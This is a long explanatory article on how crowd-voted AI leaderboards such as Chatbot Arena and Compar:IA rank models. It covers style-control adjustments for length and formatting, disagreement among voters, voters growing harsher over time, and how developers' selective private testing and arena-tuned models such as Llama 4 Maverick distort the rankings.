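P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)))

As before, s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two models. The z values measure how the two answers differ in length, headers, lists and bold text. The γ values are the weights of these differences, which the regression estimates from the votes together with the strengths. Each difference starts as a proportion:

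(feature of A − feature of B) / (feature of A + feature of B)

LMSYS divided the difference in length between two answers by their combined length, so 20 extra tokens (words or pieces of words) count for less between long answers than between short ones. The result is 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, and 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. LMSYS then rescaled the differences so that the weights could be compared.

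Length had by far the largest weight, 0.249. If models A and B are equally strong and format their answers alike, but A's answer is longer by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between answers, A's chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−0.249)), or about 56%. The extra length has the same effect as a lead of 43 rating points. The weights for lists, headers and bold text were only 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019. Increasing the use of lists by one standard deviation raises a 50% chance of winning to just 50.8%.

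Formatting may matter despite these small weights. When LMSYS left length out of the formula, the weight for lists rose to 0.111 and that for bold text to 0.056. Longer answers usually contain more formatting, so a regression that includes both has to divide a shared effect between length and formatting.

The table shows how some of the models of August 2024 moved in the overall ranking. Several of them shared a rank.

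| Model | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest (OpenAI) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI) | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini (xAI) | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The leader stayed first, but the three models that had shared sixth place ended up as many as 14 places apart. On harder questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first, and Grok-2-mini fell from fifth to thirteenth. *MedArena* (2026) later made a similar adjustment to clinicians' votes, adding a term for citations.

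### Cheerful answers win more often

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to tone and emojis. It used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort the models' answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers won 64% of their battles against neutral ones and 78% against negative ones.

Much of this advantage may come from other differences between the models. After the regression accounted for model strength, length and formatting, a very positive tone had a weight of only 0.029, compared with 0.238 for length. A neutral tone had a weight of −0.026 and a negative one −0.043. The adjustment still lowered the rankings of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta had tuned for the arena's voters, and raised that of Claude 3.7.

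Very negative answers were an exception, beating negative ones 65% of the time. Arena suggests that some users ask a model to make fun of them and then vote for the answers that do. In those cases the tone is part of what the user asked for, so it would be odd to call the preference a bias.

In LMArena's analysis, the weight for emojis was −0.004, practically zero. Surge AI says the easiest ways to climb the ranking are length, heavy formatting and emojis. LMArena's analysis supports this for length but not for emojis.

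### The French votes

The most detailed study of presentation, *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), uses votes from Compar:IA, an arena that the French government opened to the public in October 2024. It covers 137,293 decisive votes on French conversations, with 116 models in the main analysis. Zilinskas works for the platform. Some users continued their conversation after voting, so the study measured only the text visible at the time of the vote.

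They report each effect as a change in the odds of winning when an answer has one standard deviation more of a feature. An increase of 19% turns an even chance into 54%. The results depend heavily on which other features the regression includes:

| Feature | On its own | With the other formatting features | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
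| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emojis | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

In the fullest version, greater length raised the odds by 8.3%. Varied vocabulary, measured as the share of distinct words in each 50-word stretch, raised them by 16.8%. Vocabulary variety was almost unrelated to length, so its effect was easier to separate, but it may reflect precise technical terms as much as good writing.

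Length seems to matter less here than in LMSYS's analysis, but the figures aren't directly comparable because Zilinskas and colleagues used the difference in length between two answers, while LMSYS divided that difference by the answers' combined length.

Bold text had a much weaker association with votes in longer conversations. In the version with formatting only, it raised the odds by 30.1% when users voted after one question and by 7.4% when they voted after several. Perhaps formatting matters less once a voter has seen how a model follows instructions and responds to corrections. But users decide whether to continue, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

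Adjusting for formatting alone produced ratings similar to the originals overall, with a correlation of 0.985, but some models' ranks changed a lot. Mistral Large fell from 3rd to 24th, and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 rose from 45th to 27th. When the adjustment included all the features, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places.

If style control removes a bias, the adjusted ranking should agree better with tests that don't depend on votes. Zilinskas and colleagues checked this against seven measures of capability, including tests of science, mathematics and programming. They calculated rank correlations, where 1 means the same order of models:

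| Measure | Models in common | Original ranking | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (combines many tests) | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |

The correlation fell slightly on all seven measures after the adjustment for formatting, but every confidence interval for the change included zero, so there may be no true effect. The seven falls are weaker evidence than they would be if the tests were independent, because the tests cover many of the same models. Agreement with four rankings from Chatbot Arena rose slightly, again within the margin of error. Those rankings also come from votes, so they may contain the same biases.

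The test therefore doesn't support the idea that adjusted rankings measure capability better, but it doesn't refute it either, partly because the comparison with the Epoch index excluded GPT-5.3 and some of the other models that moved furthest in the rankings. Science and mathematics tests also leave out much of what people want from an answer, such as whether they can follow it.

### Bias, or part of a good answer?

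Headings can help a reader find the important part of an answer, and a complete answer often needs more words. Critics such as Surge AI treat the preference for long, formatted answers as a failure of judgment. Compar:IA switches style control on by default and describes it as removing the influence of length and formatting. If voters choose long, formatted answers because they are more useful, style control penalises models for giving useful answers.

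When longer answers win more often, voters may be impressed by length itself, or they may look for missing steps and find fewer of them in longer answers. Votes alone can't show which explanation is right, because both predict the same votes, and a regression that adjusts for length would give it the same weight either way. Subtracting the effect of length corrects an unfair advantage if voters are impressed by length, but if they are looking for missing steps, it removes part of the quality that the arena is supposed to measure.

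Comparing answers from the same model doesn't separate the effect of length from that of quality. The strength scores already account for a model that is always good and wordy, but a model may write more than usual on the questions where it has more useful things to say. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning problem, where working through the steps can make an answer both longer and better.

Some findings suggest that voters reward length and formatting when they are useful, rather than indiscriminately. Miroyan and colleagues found a weight of 0.334 for length across all their votes, but only 0.156 for simple factual questions, which rarely need a long answer. In the French data, code blocks were associated with more wins on programming tasks (+13.1%) and fewer on writing tasks (−6.1%).

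Citations are stronger evidence of bias. Miroyan and colleagues used a language model to check whether cited web pages supported the claims in about 800 conversations. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.29, and irrelevant ones had a weight of 0.27. An irrelevant citation adds nothing to an answer and may mislead the reader, so voters seem to have responded to the presence of a source without opening it. This is only a correlation, though, and answers with many citations may have had other merits.

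An experiment could separate the two explanations. An arena could show the same answer to some voters with headings and bold text and to others as plain paragraphs, assigning the versions at random. Any difference in the votes would then come from the formatting. Length is harder to test because cutting an answer usually removes content, but researchers could add padding instead. In 2024, LMSYS announced plans for randomised trials of length and formatting, and Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for such experiments in 2026.

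Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the original and adjusted rankings side by side. If a model holds about the same place in both, the dispute over whether presentation should count hardly affects it. But on Compar:IA's live ranking of 27 July 2026, style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th, so the rank of models like these depends mostly on how that dispute is settled.

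## Does one ranking hold for all voters and over time?

A Bradley–Terry ranking gives each model one score, and the gap between two scores predicts the same chance of winning for every voter. As *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) points out, the method treats differences between voters as noise around a shared ranking. A ranking that combines several years of votes also assumes that people's judgments of the same models don't change over that period.

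### The mix of voters can decide the winner

Suppose model A wins 60% of its battles against model B among one group of voters, but only 30% among a second group. A's overall result then depends on how many votes each group casts:

| Who votes | A's win rate against B | Gap in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| First group only | 60% | A leads by 70 |
| 80% first group, 20% second | 54% | A leads by 28 |
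| Half from each group | 45% | B leads by 35 |
| Second group only | 30% | B leads by 147 |

In the second row, A's win rate is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30%, or 54%. A stays ahead as long as the first group casts more than two thirds of the votes. If the second group grows from a fifth of the voters to half, B overtakes A even though neither the models nor the voters' preferences have changed.

Collecting more votes doesn't reveal that groups of voters disagree. After 10,000 battles with the 80–20 mix, A leads by 28 points with a margin of error of about 7, so A looks safely ahead, even though the second group would prefer B by a wide margin.

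Separate rankings for different groups of voters would reveal disagreement between them, but they require information about the voters. Chatbot Arena's public data don't include voters' ages, nationalities or occupations, so researchers usually group the votes by the language of the question.

### Do voters in different languages disagree?

In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a public release of about 136,000 votes on 53 models, collected between April and July 2025. To have enough votes on each pair of models, they kept 23 models and the four most common languages. This left 37,109 votes, 26,172 on English questions and the rest on questions in Polish, Russian or Chinese.

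The reversal rate for a pair of models is the chance that two language groups, drawn at random in proportion to their vote counts, prefer different models. It was 42–47% for the five pairs with the most disagreement.

Those rates are less dramatic than they sound. A reversal rate can't exceed 50%, and it doesn't depend on how strongly the groups disagree. The highest, 46.7%, was for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. English voters preferred Claude overall across 54 battles, while Polish, Russian and Chinese voters preferred Gemini overall across 17, 10 and 5 battles. The reversal rate is the chance that, of two battles drawn at random, one is in English and the other is in another language, which is 2 × 54/86 × 32/86, or 46.7%. It would be the same whether Gemini won the five Chinese battles 3 to 2 or 5 to 0.

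Chance alone could produce pairs like this. If two models are equally good in every language, all three smaller groups still have a one-in-eight chance of siding against the English majority. The 23 models form 253 pairs, so a search for the most extreme pairs should find several like this.

A real difference between languages may also come from the quality of the answers rather than from voters' taste, since a model may write good English but clumsy Polish. A single score hides the difference in either case.

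Studies that group voters in other ways give mixed results. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) computed a separate ranking for each of 115 active Chatbot Arena users. The average correlation between a user's ranking and the overall one was 0.04 with the Bradley–Terry model, which is practically no relationship, and 0.43 with Elo ratings. The large difference between the methods suggests that much of the apparent disagreement comes from ranking many models on one person's votes. Of the personal Bradley–Terry rankings, 57% were statistically indistinguishable from a random order.

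In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), by contrast, political, age and gender groups ranked the models' persuasiveness almost exactly as the whole sample did. So voters from different demographic groups don't always rank models differently.

### Replacing the ranking with a lottery

One proposed remedy is a *maximal lottery*, which gives each model a probability of being chosen instead of a rank. It uses the win rates for all pairs of models to find probabilities such that a model drawn from the lottery would win, on average, at least half of its battles against any opponent.

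If one model beats every other, the lottery gives it a probability of 100%. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by the same margin, each gets a third. The lottery can therefore represent circular results, which a single score per model can't. Adding identical copies of a model also leaves the other models' probabilities unchanged, because the copies share the original's probability.

But an ordinary maximal lottery still pools everyone's votes. In the example with two groups, it would always choose A with the 80–20 mix and B with the even one. Khalaf and colleagues therefore developed a *robust lottery*, which maximises the worst-case win rate as the mix of groups changes.

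In the same example, the win rate can fall to 30% if we always choose A (against B in the second group) and to 40% if we always choose B (against A in the first group). If the mix of groups can change without limit, the robust lottery chooses A a third of the time and B two thirds of the time, which gives a win rate of at least 43.3% against either model in either group.

On the Chatbot Arena votes, the ordinary lottery put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust lottery divided its probability among four models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. Khalaf and colleagues then tested both lotteries on a held-out fifth of the votes. The robust lottery had a higher win rate in the worst-served language group and a slightly lower one in the best-served groups.

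This test gives better evidence of real differences than the reversal rates do, because patterns that arise by luck in one set of votes usually disappear in another. Some of the gain may still come from relying less on any one model. The gap between the win rates on the original and the held-back votes shrank from about 6 percentage points to 2.

The drawback is that the lottery doesn't rank the models. A model with zero probability may be almost as good as the chosen ones or far worse, and the lottery doesn't show which. Someone also has to decide which groups count and how far their shares might shift. The result is most useful to an organisation that can offer several models, and less useful to a person who wants to pick one.

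### Publishing several rankings

Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, propose publishing a small set of rankings, which they call a portfolio, instead of a single one. They fitted 389 rankings to 89,193 decisive votes and 19,375 ties from the same 2025 release. One ranking covers all votes, and each of the others covers a language, language family, type of task or combination of these with at least 50 votes.

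A ranking *covers* a vote if it gave the winner at least a chosen probability of winning. The portfolio starts with the ranking that covers the most votes, then repeatedly adds the one that covers the most remaining votes until coverage is high enough. Five rankings covered 96% of the votes, apparently with the required probability set at 65%. The overall ranking covered only 21%.

The comparison favors the five rankings over the overall ranking, because a vote counts as covered if any one of the five predicted it. Five sets of confident but random predictions would cover about 97% of the votes, since all five would be wrong on only about one vote in 32. The high coverage therefore doesn't show that voters fall into five groups with distinct preferences.

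The rankings in the portfolio make that interpretation even less plausible. At the 65% setting, the procedure chose rankings from questions in Thai, creative questions in Dutch, mathematics questions in Japanese, programming questions in Arabic and questions in Romanian that required specialist knowledge. None came from questions in English, the most common language in the data.

Small groups of votes tend to produce extreme rankings. Placing 52 models on one scale requires 51 score differences, and 50 votes are too few to estimate them reliably. Moondra and colleagues tested each group's ranking on the same votes they had used to fit it, so even a group with no shared preferences could look consistent. They also found that scores spread much more widely in language groups than in random groups of votes, but that comparison is informative only if the random groups were equally small.

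They also report that 72% of decisive votes cancel out, because another voter made the opposite choice between the same two models. This could happen even if everyone had the same preferences. If each voter has a 64% chance of choosing A over B, then in 100 battles B would get about 36 votes, which would cancel 36 of A's, for a total of 72.

Their statement that the leading model had only a 53% chance of beating the 50th-ranked model uses the wrong scale. The two were 50 points apart, which corresponds to a 57% chance on the Elo scale that Chatbot Arena uses.

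A better test would assign each new vote to a ranking in advance, by its language and task, and check whether that ranking predicts the winner better than the overall one does. Even if it does, readers would have to work out which ranking applies to them, and each ranking would be based on fewer votes. Splitting the votes equally among five rankings would make the confidence intervals about 2.2 times as wide.

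### Close races between similar models

A single score can also give the wrong odds for closely related models. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes from 2023 and 2024. Meta's Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive battles against the smaller Llama 3 8B, but the two models' results against shared opponents implied a win rate of only 60.3%.

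Across all pairs of versions of the same model, the gap in log-odds was 1.37 times as large as the scores predicted, relative to unrelated pairs. A predicted win rate of 70% would become 76%. One likely reason is that related models give similar answers, so the vote depends on the few details in which one is better. Bakshi and colleagues found that correcting for this barely changed the ranking, so the correction matters more to a developer comparing a new version with the old one than to someone reading the whole table.

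The order at the top can still depend on a few votes. In one set of 57,477 votes, the top two models were both versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, found that removing two votes was enough to swap them. Removing three changed which models were in the top five.

Huang and colleagues estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, because trying every combination of votes would take far too long. They then removed the most influential votes and fitted the ranking again. The second fit confirmed each reversal, though the method may have missed a smaller set of votes that would also have reversed the ranking.

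In the two decisive votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had unexpectedly lost to the models ranked 43rd and 45th. Without those losses, it moved ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. Such upsets have a large influence because a loss by a model with a 90% chance of winning pulls its score down nine times as hard as a loss by a model with a 10% chance.

Huang and colleagues repeated the test on other arenas and on MT-Bench, which has 80 prepared questions:

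| Data | Judges | Votes removed to change first place | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Public | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | Public | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena (web applications) | Public | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (web search) | Public | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench | AI judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
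| MT-Bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

These are worst cases, in which someone picks the most influential votes to remove. When Huang and colleagues removed 1% of the votes at random, Chatbot Arena's leader stayed first in 77 of 100 trials, and the leaders of the other rankings stayed first every time. The two GPT-4 versions were nearly tied, so removing very few votes was enough to reverse their order.

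Chatbot Arena's confidence intervals show which models are nearly tied, but the ranking is still sensitive to a small number of votes. Even when models with overlapping intervals could share first place, removing 29 votes changed which models shared it.

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench held up better because of its expert judges and carefully written questions. Expert judges can't be the whole explanation, since MT-Bench was also more robust than the public arenas when an AI was the judge. MT-Bench also compares only six models, and a ranking is harder to overturn when the leader is further ahead. Rankings can be fragile in this way even without disagreement between voters. Removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games changed the top team in a ranking of the NBA.

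### Voters became harder to please

People often complain that an AI model has become worse. The developer may have changed it, but users may also have come to expect more. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, separated these explanations by studying models that stayed the same. They used 1,260,967 Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Every model in these votes was either a dated version that its developer had promised not to change or a model with fixed, published weights.

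The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% overall, and for the same pair of models it rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. The share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average.

From January to August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. These votes replaced decisive votes, while the share of ties hardly changed. When voters chose an answer, they picked the stronger model about as often in August as in January. The estimated trend was 0.00 points a month, with a margin of error of at most about 2 points in either direction over the whole period.

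The choices were less stable in 2023, when the stronger model's share at one point fell 9.4 points below its May level. Few people were voting then, and they were comparing a small set of models. Opposite changes in different pairs could also cancel out in the overall average.

Because a "both are bad" vote counts as a draw, more of these votes can still shrink the rating gaps between models. If the stronger model always wins two thirds of the decisive votes, it leads by about 75 rating points when 64% of all votes are decisive, but by only 58 when 50% are.

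#### Ruling out other causes

Harder questions could make the same models look worse, so Chen and colleagues adjusted for the question's language, whether it involved code or mathematics, seven difficulty labels and conversation length. This reduced the monthly rise only slightly, to 1.57 points. For easy English questions in one-turn conversations, the monthly rise was still 1.30 points.

The voting records contained no text, so the researchers couldn't compare votes on identical questions. For questions marked as frequently repeated, the estimate was 1.61 points, but the uncertainty range included zero. Part of the trend could therefore be due to the questions changing in ways the labels missed.

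One test of the effect of the website's design used the public history of its code, which showed 56 changes to the battle page. The test estimated the trend only within the periods between changes, so a sudden jump at a redesign couldn't contribute to it. The share still rose by 1.03 points a month. Around the eleven largest changes, the share jumped by an average of 1.6 points, up or down, the same as around 36 comparison dates.

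A developer can also change how it runs a model without changing the model itself, for example by adding hidden instructions or limiting answer length. Such changes often affect how much the model writes. For pairs of models whose answer lengths stayed stable, the monthly rise was 1.16 points.

The remaining explanation is a change in the voters. Users who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote, by 1.25 points per month of later arrival. New users don't fully explain the change, because returning voters also became harsher, by 1.90 points a month. When the same voter judged the same pair at least a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points a month. The records identify voters by network address, so they may sometimes count several people as one voter.

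Better models may have raised people's expectations. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the average rating of the models in battles rose by 245 points, yet the site-wide share of "both are bad" votes went from 19.4% to 20.6%. Voters may also have learned to notice more mistakes. The votes can't distinguish between these explanations or show whether the trend continued after August 2024.

#### Correcting the drift with unchanged models

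If voters become harsher towards all models, an arena can measure the change on some models and subtract it from the results of others. Suppose the share of "both are bad" votes rises by 7 percentage points on unchanged reference pairs. If the share for another model rises from 15% to 22%, stricter voting explains the whole increase. If it rises to 27%, stricter voting leaves 5 points unexplained, and the model may have become worse.

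Chen and colleagues tested this correction on 18 frequently judged models. For each model, they estimated the drift only from pairs that didn't include it. The correction reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19, and the number of models that seemed to be getting significantly worse fell from 17 to three.

An arena has to keep some old models in its battles for this to work. The reference models also keep receiving new questions, so showing voters the same saved questions and answers would give a stricter comparison. Chen and colleagues recommend publishing the uncorrected figures as well, because people's needs may really have grown, and an answer that was good enough in 2023 may not be good enough now.

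## Can developers or voters distort the leaderboard?

A developer can test many versions of a model and release only the one with the best score, or tune a model to please the arena's voters. Voters can also try to raise or lower a model's ranking with dishonest votes. The most detailed evidence about developers dates from the spring of 2025, when a critical study and a dispute over one of Meta's models led Chatbot Arena to change some of its rules.

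### The best of ten lucky scores

Developers can enter unreleased models in Chatbot Arena's battles under codenames. According to LMArena, AI companies test many variations of a model before release anyway, and the site lets the public take part in that testing.

Choosing the version with the highest score also selects for luck. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions and each gets 3,000 votes. Each score has a standard error of about 6.3 points, so the ten scores differ by chance. The highest of ten such scores lies on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value, or about 10 points. The developer gains those points without having improved the model. The gain grows slowly with the number of versions and shrinks with the number of votes:

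| Equally good versions tested | Expected gain at 1,000 votes each | Expected gain at 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

A ten-point gain raises a model's expected win rate by only about 1.4 percentage points, but it can change the ranking near the top. In mid-November 2026, it would have lifted the fifth-placed model from 1504 to 1514, above the third-placed model at 1511.

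The published confidence interval doesn't allow for this selection. A 95% interval lies entirely above the true value 2.5% of the time for a single score, but 22% of the time for the best of ten.

New votes gradually remove the advantage because they are independent of the luck that raised the early score. If the released version collects another 3,000 votes, the 10-point gain falls to 5. However, launch announcements use the early score. SciArena avoids private testing by admitting only publicly available models.

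Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, tried this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer can exploit ordinary noise by submitting several copies and keeping only the best score.

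### When the versions really differ

Private versions usually aren't identical, and the two sides disagree most about this case. Singh and colleagues simulated versions of unequal quality. The main text of their paper reports a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 versions, while a summary box reports about 100 points from only ten.

LMArena replied that these figures depended on how much the simulated versions differed, and that the researchers had chosen this difference arbitrarily. Its own simulation gave a gain of about 11 points for 50 tests with 3,000 votes. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, added that identifying a truly better version is part of a benchmark's purpose.

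Suppose the true scores of ten versions of a model have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each version gets 3,000 votes. The highest measured score will be about 32 points above the average version. About 29 of those points reflect a real difference in how much voters like the model, and the other 3 are luck.

LMArena is therefore right that the luck is small and temporary. But a developer who tests only one version also misses the 29 real points. If one company tests ten versions and its rival tests one, the first can rank higher even if its models are weaker on average. The 29 points also measure only what the arena's voters prefer, which may include a style that other users don't want.

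### Who tested how many versions?

Singh and colleagues combined several sources covering two million battles and examined 243 public models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which builds language models and enters them in the arena, so they have a competitive interest. The team began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in few battles.

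The public data leave out private models. To find them, the researchers used a script to ask the unnamed models in 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 who had trained them. The site discards votes from conversations in which a model reveals its identity, so the script had little effect on the ranking.

| Developer | Private versions in the main arena | Additional versions in the image-question arena |
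|---|---|---|
| Meta | 27 | 16 |
| Google | 10 | 0 |
| Amazon | 7 | 0 |
| Cohere | 4 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 1 |
| Nvidia | 2 | 0 |
| xAI, Alibaba, Reka and StepFun | 1 each | 0 |

Cohere's four entries in the main arena were part of the researchers' experiments. The researchers couldn't identify the developers of another 14 models, and a model's answer about its origin is sometimes wrong. Several of LMArena's own experimental models, for example, answered that they were ChatGPT. The count also covers the months before Meta released Llama 4, so Meta's lead may not be typical of the whole year.

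Singh and colleagues accused the site of an unstated policy that favoured a few large companies. LMArena answered that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that large laboratories submit more models because they build more. It also said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as it had helped OpenAI or xAI test.

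The site had publicly stated by April 2024 that developers could test unreleased models anonymously (Willison, 2024). But LMArena promised in its reply that a future policy would "explicitly state" that every developer could test several versions, which suggests that the old policy was unclear on this point. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and suspect that only some developers knew about the option, but smaller laboratories may have had fewer versions to test.

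The site first responded to the study by saying that it published a score only for the model a developer released. Willison was disappointed because he thought this answer skipped over a point in the paper. The rule stops a company from advertising one version's score and releasing another version, but the company can still release whichever version scored highest.

### Battles as training data

Private testing also gives developers data. A company that runs its model on its own servers receives every question the arena sends to the model. If another firm hosts the model, the developer can request only 20% of the data from its battles. When Singh and colleagues entered three versions of a model instead of one, the share of the arena's questions they received rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

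Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the arena's data and Google 19.2%, while the 41 models with fully open licences had received 8.9% between them. LMArena called the 8.9% figure misleading because open models made up 40.9% by its own count. Most of this disagreement is about the definition of "open". LMArena includes models such as Llama, which anyone can download but which have restrictive licences. Singh and colleagues list those separately, at 29.7%, so their total for all downloadable models is 38.6%.

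They also found that some models appeared far more often than others. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took part in 34 of the 100 battles they sampled on 28 February 2025, while no model from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, appeared in more than 3.5% of the battles sampled on any day. These are peaks from small daily samples, so they exaggerate the usual gap. LMArena said it showed the best models more often to improve users' experience. That is a reasonable aim for a free chat site, but the practice also gives the leading companies more data for building their next models.

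To estimate how useful the data are, Singh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on three mixtures of examples. They then compared its answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Share of arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Correct answers on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
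| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms. LMArena replied that this doesn't prove a gain on the live site, since ArenaHard has fixed questions and an AI judge. The objection is fair, but Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard's rankings correlate closely with those from human votes.

The researchers interpret the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the model had learned to do well in the arena without improving more generally. The experiment doesn't establish this, because a model could become much better at writing helpful answers without scoring higher on a multiple-choice test. Open-ended questions from another source would be a better test.

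Past questions might be useful partly because some are asked again. Of the questions that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January 2025.

### The two Llama 4 Mavericks

The clearest case of a model tuned for the arena came from Meta. When the company released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417, which placed the model second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Willison quotes the announcement, in which Meta attributed the score to "an experimental chat version".

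The version Meta submitted was different from the one people could download. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), Meta disclosed in the small print of its documentation that it had optimised the submitted version for conversation. The Verge noted that this didn't explicitly break the site's rules. A Meta spokesperson said the company experimented with "all types of custom variants", and its head of generative AI denied a separate rumour that Meta had trained the models on test questions.

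The site said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "customized" to please human voters, and that Meta's reading of the policy did not match what the site expected. The site also published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and added the downloadable version to the arena (Willison, 2025). The model's answers in those battles were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emojis.

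By 12 April, the downloadable version ranked 32nd (The Decoder, *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, 2025). Style control had lowered the submitted version only from second to fifth. It may therefore correct for only a small part of the effect of such tuning, though the comparison would be fairer with adjusted ranks for both versions.

The downloadable model performed respectably for its time, ranking 15th of 101 models at its release on an index that combines many tests, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page. It has since dropped to 160th of 248. Yann LeCun, then Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

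### Retired models

Singh and colleagues also objected to how the site retired models. Of the 243 public models, 205 had almost stopped appearing in battles by spring 2025, but only 47 were on the official list of retired models. The site had retired 80% of proprietary models, 88% of downloadable models with restrictive licences and 89% of fully open ones. This gap of eight or nine percentage points is modest, and the models' age or weakness could explain some of it.

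Retiring a model can distort the ranking if the questions change afterwards. The share of questions in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model with excellent Russian that was retired in 2023 would have been tested on few Russian questions, and its old results would still affect its opponents' scores.

The researchers simulated this with four models and two kinds of task. In one run, all four models stayed for 2,000 battles. In the other, one model left halfway through, just before the second task became common, and the final ranking changed. Real differences may be much smaller than the extreme ones in the simulation, where one model beat another 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% of the time on the second. A second simulation showed that scores become unreliable when too few battles connect old and new models, but the researchers didn't show that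 Chatbot Arena's network of battles had become disconnected.

### What changed in the rules

LMArena accepted some of the study's recommendations. The table compares them with Arena's policy of 30 April 2026 and a later version:

| Recommendation in 2025 | Arena's rules in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the scores of all private versions, with no withdrawals | The public ranking includes only publicly available models |
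| Set a fixed limit, such as three private versions at a time | Developers may test several versions, as far as the system allows |
| Retire the same share of open and proprietary models | Retirement depends on availability, newer versions, price and score |
| Choose pairs to reduce uncertainty | Public models typically have equal chances, with adjustments for new and leading ones |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list of models retired from battles |

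The later version of Arena's policy also responds to the problem that Maverick exposed. Developers must confirm in writing that the model they release is the one they tested, and they have two weeks to release it. Arena can remove a model if the two versions differ.

In its reply to the study, LMArena also promised to mark a score as provisional if the developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel. The label would stay until the released model had collected 2,000 new votes. If a developer had tested 27 equally good versions with 3,000 votes each, the expected gain from luck would fall only from 13 points to about 8 by the time the label disappeared.

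The main disagreement is still unresolved. Readers still can't see how many versions a company tried or how the other versions scored, so they can't correct for selection themselves.

### Dishonest voters

Hiding the models' names protects the vote only if people can't recognise a model from its answers. Singh and colleagues cite research from 2025 showing that dishonest voters can recognise models this way and then target particular ones with few resources. The rankings of nearly tied models are the easiest to change.

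Chatbot Arena's defences include checks for automated visitors, limits on the number of votes from one network address and software that looks for malicious users. Outsiders cannot easily measure how much manipulation gets through, because the site removes suspicious votes before it releases data.

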